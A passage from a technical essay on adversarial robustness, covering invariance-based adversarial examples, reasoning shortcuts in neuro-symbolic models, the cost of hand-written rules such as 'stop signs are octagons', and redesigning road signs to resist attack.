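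The proof was correct, but it relied on a specification that wrongly assumed a digit keeps its class when any pixel changes by up to 0.4. If paper is 0 and ink is 1, this limit lets an attacker fade the ink to 0.6 and darken the paper to 0.4. A limit of 0.5 would let the attacker turn every digit into the same grey square.

The usual formula for robust accuracy also assumes that altering an input does not change its true answer. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that the formula compares the model's answer for the altered input with the true answer for the original one. It therefore measures whether the model's answer is stable, even when the correct answer has changed.

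Hand-written rules can have the same flaw. One rule described earlier protects a digit classifier by rounding every pixel to ink or paper. If someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding the missing strokes in a grey of 0.4, people can read a 4, but rounding turns the new strokes back into paper. Jacobsen and colleagues show a pair of images like this, which look different to people but become identical after rounding. Learned robustness has the same problem, because a person still chooses how to measure the change to an input and how large a change the model should tolerate.

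### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Excessive robustness does not always reduce accuracy on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in a tidy dataset but do not define it. In their digit images, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains useful after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, but a bold 1 could have as many bright pixels as an 8.

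A simplified version has two features. The first, x₁, is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second, x₂, is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 99% of the data. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁, and therefore the true label, but cannot reverse the sign of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ scores 99% by the usual measure of robust accuracy, yet the attacker can make it wrong on every input. Testing would not reveal this because the test data contain no altered inputs with new labels.

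### What the alignment lemma rules out

A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a distance placed every input closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another, someone could keep one labelled example of each digit and correctly classify any new image by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier f could define a perfect distance between x and x′ as 0 when f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise.

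The result also applies to hand-written invariants. Let T be the set of pairs of inputs with the same true answer, and let R be the set of pairs that a defence forces the model to answer identically. If R contains a pair that is not in T, the model must get at least one of the two inputs wrong. If T contains a pair that is not in R, the defence does not protect the model when an attacker turns one of those inputs into the other. A complete specification would need R = T, and anyone who could write that down could already classify every input.

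A partial rule only needs R to lie inside T, which the lemma does not rule out. For example, changing each colour value by at most 1/255 almost never alters what a clear photograph shows, so a rule that the label must stay the same under such changes is nearly always true. However, this rule does not cover most attacks.

The octagon rule is partial in a different way, because it only excludes labels. If someone repaints a 30 speed limit sign to read 80, the rule still allows the correct new label, and the rest of the classifier has to detect the change. A true rule that only excludes answers cannot cause an invariance-based error, as long as the program reads the property correctly.

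Even a true partial rule can have side effects when a network learns it from examples. Digit networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 were more likely than an ordinary network to miss the new digits made with larger changes. A network trained against changes of up to 0.2 was also worse than an ordinary network at noticing new digits made with changes of 0.3, even though it had only 6% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks of that size. Training had made these networks less sensitive to changes beyond the trained limit while giving them little protection there. A rule written as a separate step in a program does not have this side effect, because it applies only where its conditions are met.

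### Photographs

The standard CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 is large enough to change the correct label of some images. Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 attacked images in which the labelled object was no longer recognisable. For 39% of these, most of their human judges gave the same new answer as the network. The benchmark counts those answers as mistakes, so a network that gave the original label would score higher.

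In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make small edits that turned CIFAR-10 photographs and photographed house numbers into other classes. Ordinary networks usually gave the new label, but adversarially trained ones kept the old label more often as the attacks used in training grew larger. The adversarially trained networks also made more mistakes on unaltered training images that were close to one of these edited images, which may partly explain why they lose accuracy on unaltered images. However, the researchers mainly used an ordinary network to check that the edits had changed the class, so the comparison favours ordinary networks.

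With larger changes, ordinary networks fail too. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually turned a picture of a goose into one that looks like a terrier, while the network remained highly confident that it showed a goose. The method worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The final picture can also count as a standard adversarial example, since it is a real terrier photograph with slight changes that make the network output "goose". Without a limit on the size of the change, the same image can therefore be an example of both failures, ignoring a change that alters the true answer and reacting to one that does not.

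Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the full set of images that a network assigns to a given class. They adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence, then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. The figure was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those with lower figures tended to have higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks assigned vastly more images to a class than people would.

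This suggests that as networks become more robust, they also reject more meaningless images, even if robust training makes them miss some real changes of class. But part of the correlation may come from the method. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment, so its images stay close to the noise they started from, and noise varies in almost every direction.

### Memorised facts and familiar tasks

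Models can also learn to ignore important changes because familiar patterns are nearly always right. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models from that year, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pictures with one altered detail, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones. About 76% of their answers matched the familiar fact, such as four legs for a dog. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background seems to have prompted many of the memorised answers.

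*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) found a similar problem when it tested language models from 2025 on 50 programming tasks. Swapping a key word, such as "max" for "min", changed the task, but 46% of the resulting programs still passed the tests for the original one. In some cases the instructions may have been ambiguous, because the function kept a name that described the old task. With a neutral name, the share fell to 34%. The models also guessed missing instructions too readily. With the original function name, they still passed 85% of the time after the researchers deleted 90% of the description.

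### Training on both kinds of failure

One remedy is data augmentation. During training, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted digits slightly before attacking them, which makes it harder for a network to rely on accidental features of tidy images. These networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

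Training on label-changing examples is more direct. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, asked ten people to label 500 altered digits and trained a model on these digits alongside ordinary attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under usual attacks | Accuracy on label-changing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
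| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Usual attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Usual attacks, then label-changing examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once gives the best combined accuracy if between 43% and 90% of attacks change the true label. Outside that range, one of the first two networks is better. The human labels were essential, since an ordinary network's clean accuracy fell to 7.9% when the researchers trained it on labels assigned by the program that made the examples. Both robustness tests used only 100 images, and collecting human labels for a larger task would be expensive.

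The same tradeoff appears in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained language models to ignore synonym swaps, on the assumption that these preserve meaning. For RoBERTa, a language model tested on whether one sentence follows from another, this training cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 31% to 10%. But it raised the success rate of antonym attacks, which replace a word with its opposite and succeed when the model's answer stays the same, from 56% to 67%. Some antonym swaps do not change the correct answer, so these last two rates probably overstate the problem, but this should affect both versions of the model.

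Their remedy adds two terms to the training loss:

α·d(x, x_syn) + β·max(0, m − d(x, x_ant)).

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, x_syn is the text with words replaced by synonyms, x_ant is the text with a word replaced by its opposite, and α, β and m are constants. The first term pulls the synonym version towards the original, and the second pushes the opposite version away until it is at least m away. This reduced the success rate of opposite-word attacks to 39%, and a variant reduced it to 33%. But synonym attacks still succeeded about 27% of the time, so most of the original protection was gone.

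Other researchers have tried to correct the specification. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes a CIFAR-10 image of a frog that looks partly like a deer after changes of up to 16/255. Standard training would still require the label "frog", whereas the paper's method is meant to match the answer a person would give.

Muthukumar and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a distance that depends on the direction of the change:

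d(x, δ) = max over u of max(0, δ·u) / g(x, u).

Each u is a direction from x towards a training image of another class, and g is half the distance to that image. If the other image is 40 units away, a change that moves x 10 units towards it has a score of 10/20, or 0.5, and the limit is 1. Noise that doesn't point in any of these directions can be much larger before it reaches the limit. On ImageNet, this score separated blur, noise and similar disturbances from changes of class far better than the ℓ∞ norm did.

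Computing this distance exactly would require knowing the true boundary of every class, as expected from the alignment lemma. The practical version uses 50 training images per class instead. The class-changing examples in its tests also replaced the whole picture with another one, which is easier to recognise than a local edit. If a pineapple were painted over a goldfinch, the change might not point towards any of the stored images, so the distance could still treat it as harmless. Distances learned from human judgements of similarity would not need stored images, but they rely on neural networks, which attackers can also fool.

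## What it costs to write rules down and keep them true

Even a simple specification takes human work. "Stop signs are octagons" is easy to write, but a program must be able to recognise shapes before it can use the rule. To train a model to do this, Chandrasekaran and colleagues spent about 40 hours cropping and labelling 3,138 signs by hand, or about 46 seconds per sign.

That is little work, partly because the shapes didn't have to be labelled by hand. Anyone who knows which sign a photograph shows can look up its shape in a table with 43 rows. The larger expense is the laser scanner, which every car would have to carry.

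| System | Human work or data | Models to run | Extra sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-first sign classifier | 40 hours of cropping and labelling | 2 | Laser scanner |
| Linked road-sign detectors | Rules for 12 kinds of sign | 19 | None |
| Certified animal classifier | 85 attributes, 1,590 rules | Up to 114 | None |
| Drone control invariants | About five test flights per vehicle | One set of equations | None |
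| Monotonic malware detector | Expert review of 13 categories of features | 1 | None |
| CaMeL | A policy for each tool | 2 language models | None |

Most of the human work happens once, although policies and flight models need revising when the tools or vehicles change. The extra models add computation for every input.

### Stop signs that are not octagons

A rule also has to stay true wherever the system is used. Japanese stop signs are inverted triangles, and the only German sign with that shape is "give way". A German shape-first classifier that read the shape correctly would therefore label every Japanese stop sign "give way", regardless of anything else in the camera image, including the word STOP. In Cuba, where the stop sign is round, the same classifier would choose among 25 round signs, none of which is a stop sign.

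A network trained only on German photographs would probably misread these signs too. The difference is that the hand-written structure makes the mistake certain.

International agreements only partly reduce the work of keeping rules accurate. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals used to allow two stop signs, the red octagon and a circle with an inverted triangle inside it. An amendment that dropped the circle took effect on 12 November 2026, but Chile and the Netherlands rejected it, and the United States follows its own manual. Signs already on the roadside can also remain after the treaty drops them. The numbering of the signs changed too, so a rule file that used the old codes would need rewriting.

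Rules about colour and place can also go out of date or miss exceptions. American stop signs were yellow until 1954, so the colour check described earlier would have rejected them. A rule allowing stop signs only at junctions would reject the folding stop sign that North American school buses extend while children are crossing.

A car that crosses borders needs a table of sign rules for each country, with dates and exceptions, and a reliable way to tell which country it is in. A false GPS position could load the wrong table, although a sudden jump from Germany to Japan would be easy to catch. Road authorities decide how signs look, but the car maker ships the software, so its staff have to follow the changes in every country and test the new rules.

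Engineers can avoid some of this work by treating the octagon's permissive and preventive rules separately. The permissive rule is that every octagonal sign is a stop sign. A car could enforce it nearly everywhere, since the Vienna Convention gives no other sign that shape, and it is the rule violated when stickers make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. The preventive rule, that every stop sign is an octagon, is false in Japan and Cuba, so a car could enforce it only in countries where someone has checked it. Elsewhere the car would be easier to trick into stopping for a sign that is not a stop sign, but it would still be protected against missing a real one.

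### One alarm in a thousand

Even a true rule raises false alarms, because the program sometimes misreads the property. Let q be the share of frames under attack, t the share of attacks that the check catches, and f the share of normal frames that it wrongly flags. The chance that an alarm is right is

P(attack | alarm) = q·t / ( q·t + (1 − q)·f ).

Suppose one frame in a million is attacked, the check catches 99% of attacks, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of normal frames. A million frames then produce about one correct alarm and 1,000 false ones. At 20 frames per second, the car gets a false alarm about every 50 seconds. Catching every attack would hardly change the ratio. To make half the alarms correct, the engineer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in a million normal frames.

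Requiring two flagged frames in a row would achieve that if the errors were independent, but they usually aren't, because a dirty or unfamiliar sign can trigger the check in frame after frame. It makes more sense to count signs than frames. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' shape reader was wrong about 2% of test signs. If the car compared the shape reader's output with the camera network's, a driver who passed 100 signs a day would get about two conflicts a day. If one sign in a million carried an attack, attacks would cause about one conflict in 20,000. Some of the other conflicts would still be useful, because they would catch the network's ordinary mistakes.

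The system then needs a policy for conflicts. If the rule always wins, the car inherits every error of the shape reader, and if the network always wins, the rule adds nothing. A third option is to respond cautiously. With p as the chance that a conflict comes from an attack, a response is worthwhile if

p · (cost of ignoring an attack) > (1 − p) · (cost of a needless response).

When p is one in a thousand, a response is worthwhile only if ignoring an attack would be about 1,000 times as bad as responding needlessly. Emergency braking on a highway may well fail this test, because it can cause a crash. Easing off the accelerator and rereading the sign from closer probably passes, and checking a map has almost no downside. It seems sensible to start with the least disruptive response and brake only if the conflict persists.

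Any cautious response also gives attackers a new target. Someone who wants to stop traffic only has to make the network and the shape reader disagree, which they can do by fooling either one, instead of making the car read a particular wrong sign. A cardboard octagon beside a highway might stop cars without causing any disagreement, because it satisfies the rule. An attacker could also trigger harmless alarms until the operator makes the check less sensitive, then carry out the real attack. The formula treats q as a fixed property of the road even though an attacker can choose it.

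### Right answers from wrong concepts

The octagon detector learned from shape labels, but labels for other properties can be expensive. To avoid that expense, engineers can train a neuro-symbolic system on final answers alone. In such a system, a network turns an image into concepts, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and a logical step applies rules to them to derive the answer. Engineers hope the rules will force the network to learn the right concepts.

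*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a car has to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still gives the right action every time, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

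To count the shortcuts, let g be the true concepts in an image, α the function that turns them into the concepts the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A shortcut is any α that changes at least one concept but satisfies

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Two concepts give four combinations. The network has to classify "no light, no pedestrian" correctly, because only that combination means "go". The other three all mean "stop", so the network can classify each of them as any of the three. This gives 3³ = 27 possible functions, of which 26 are shortcuts. More photographs would not help, since the data already contain every combination.

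*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. If swapping two concepts leaves every rule satisfied, as it does for red lights and pedestrians here, the network cannot learn from the rules alone which concept is which.

One remedy is to make the network read each concept separately. In the example, one detector would respond only to lights and another only to pedestrians, and both would have to be right. Marconato and colleagues tested this on two small tasks with complete data: adding handwritten digits and finding whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. Between 83% and 100% of the models trained without this restriction learned a shortcut, compared with none of those trained with it.

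The restriction is not enough when the data leave out some combinations. If every pedestrian in the training images crosses at a red light, the pedestrian detector can miss all of them and the car will still stop for the light. In another digit task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Three neuro-symbolic systems had F1 scores between 85% and 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits.

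A shortcut could also remove the protection a rule should give. Suppose engineers train a system on the rule that a stop sign is red and octagonal, using only the names of signs as labels. If every red sign in the data is a stop sign, the "octagon" detector can learn to respond to red instead of shape. The system would pass its ordinary tests, but an attacker could defeat both parts of the rule by changing the sign's colour.

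### How many labels the concepts need

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a set of tests for measuring the problem. On a digit task, the neuro-symbolic system DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 0.94 for the sums but 0.06 for the digits. The table shows results on simulated driving scenes, with the last column giving results under new traffic rules for emergencies.

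| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The first two models have the traffic rules built in, but their concepts were barely better than those recovered from the two networks without rules. This comparison is rough because the recovery method is noisy. A network without built-in rules also scored best under the new rules, even though being able to change a rule without retraining is supposed to be a strength of systems that have them built in.

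The suite includes a program that counts shortcuts before anyone trains a model or pays for labels. For the task with three bits, it finds that 24 ways of reading the bits fit the complete data, though only one is correct. With a single training example, 192 fit. An engineer could use the count to decide whether to add a rule, collect different data or label the concepts.

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, labelling the concepts is the only general remedy that is sure to work. It can take a long time. One dataset of real dashboard-camera images that both groups describe has 16,082 training images and 21 concepts, so labelling every concept in every image takes about 338,000 yes-or-no answers. At two seconds each, that would take nearly 190 hours, almost five times what the road-sign study needed.

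In Marconato and colleagues' tests on these images, the labels raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its score for actions from 71.4% to 68.2%. Some of the labels were also poor. Annotators had often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and the network learned to do the same.

Remedies that take less effort work well on small tasks. When Marconato and colleagues trained systems to predict both the sum and the product of two digits, the F1 score for the digits rose to at least 98%. The second task acts as another rule, and few wrong readings of the digits satisfy both rules.

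Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, needed only one labelled image per concept. Their network turns each image into a point z and compares it with a prototype, the average point of the labelled examples of a concept. The probability of concept c is proportional to

exp( −‖z − prototype of c‖² ).

The network must place each image near the right example as well as satisfy the rules, which makes shortcuts harder to learn. With this prototype method, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on digits and from 25% to 94% on coloured shapes. On the shapes, ordinary pretraining on the labelled images and altered copies of them reached 91%, so most of that gain came from having labels at all. Leaving one concept without an example cut the prototype method's score to 65%.

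The method helped much less on real driving data. With 126 labelled images, the concept score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, and results varied widely between runs. The starting score is far below the 39.4% that Marconato and colleagues report for the same data, so the two studies probably trained or scored their models differently. A handful of labels has not yet solved the problem outside small tasks.

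### Redesigning the signs

Learning the rules from data would save writing them by hand, but errors in the data can then end up in the rules. This happened with the network-traffic rules, where a single false record could delete a rule. Road signs offer another possibility, because people decide what they look like. An American committee chose the octagon for stop signs in 1922, and the shape lets drivers recognise the sign even from behind.

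Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, looked for signs that a network can classify more robustly. They extended the formula for adversarial training so that it also chooses the design S of the signs:

min_{S, f} E[ max_δ L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Here x is an image of a sign with design S, y is its label, and δ is the attacker's change. For each of seven warning and prohibition signs, the program first picked the most robust symbol from a small set of alternatives, then adjusted that symbol's colour step by step to reduce the loss under attack. The shapes of the signs stayed the same.

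The table compares adversarially trained networks on the existing and new designs. The last column shows how often people recognised the signs.

| Attack | Signs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes up to 8/255 | Existing | 87.84% | 49.25% | 94% |
| Changes up to 8/255 | Redesigned | 93.47% | 74.43% | 90% |
| Stickers on about 5% of the image | Existing | 95.81% | 67.53% | 94% |
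| Stickers on about 5% of the image | Redesigned | 97.11% | 83.86% | 93% |

A 25-point gain is very large compared with typical gains from learned robustness, and clean accuracy improved too. Colour contributed more than the choice of symbol. But all the images were synthetic, and the attacks were digital. The 108 participants had seen a key to the signs just before the test, so their scores are weak evidence of how drivers would do when meeting a new sign at speed.

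The two attacks also led to different designs, and a country can print only one. Shua and colleagues found similar gains with three kinds of network, but they optimised the signs separately for each, so it is unclear whether one printed design would help cars from different makers.

In *RED*, Yang (2024) changed the signs' background instead. The classifier reads many small pieces of a sign separately and takes a majority vote, so a sticker affects only the pieces it covers. On existing signs, many pieces are plain red or white and could belong to several signs. Yang's program gives each sign its own grid of colours, so almost any piece identifies it.

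On American signs with a patch covering 30% of the image, accuracy was 10% without a defence, 63% with voting on the existing signs, and 95% with voting on the new ones. On clean images, accuracy stayed at 99% with the new signs, but voting on the existing signs reduced it to 82%. Yang printed several of the signs and photographed each about 50 times in different places and weather, and accuracy stayed at about 95% with a 30% patch. An attack that used several small patches to exploit the voting was hardly more effective.

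These results are promising, but the redesigned signs would be hard to introduce. A stop sign with a coloured grid is no longer plainly red, so drivers would have to learn it and existing colour checks might reject it. Countries would have to agree on the designs and replace their signs. Until they finished, cars would have to accept both versions, and attackers could keep using the old ones. As Yang points out, the method also can't help with pedestrians or animals, because nobody can redesign them.

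### How the bill compares with learned robustness

Mumuni and Mumuni list the need for many attacked examples as a drawback of adversarial training. However, a program can make those examples automatically, while people have to label octagons and pedestrians. Adversarial training also needs no table of national rules and no laser scanner. Its main drawbacks are lower accuracy on clean inputs and more computation, with each training step taking about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

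The extra computation for adversarial training is done once, whereas extra detectors run on every frame. If an ordinary training step on one image takes as much computation as three runs of the network, adversarial training on 500 million images, the number used for the CIFAR-10 record, takes an extra 12 billion runs. A program with 19 networks instead of one needs 18 extra runs per frame. If all the networks are the same size, a fleet of 10,000 cars processing 20 frames per second would reach 12 billion extra runs in about an hour. A shape check with one small extra network would take much longer to reach the same amount of computation, and would be far easier to fit into a car.

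Hand-written rules are easier to update than networks when the world changes. If a country replaces its round stop signs with octagons, an engineer can correct the rule by editing one line, while a network may need new photographs, labels and more training. But someone first has to notice that the rule has become false. Records of conflicts between the rule and the network could help, because a rule that suddenly fails at stop signs all over one country is more likely to be out of date than under attack.
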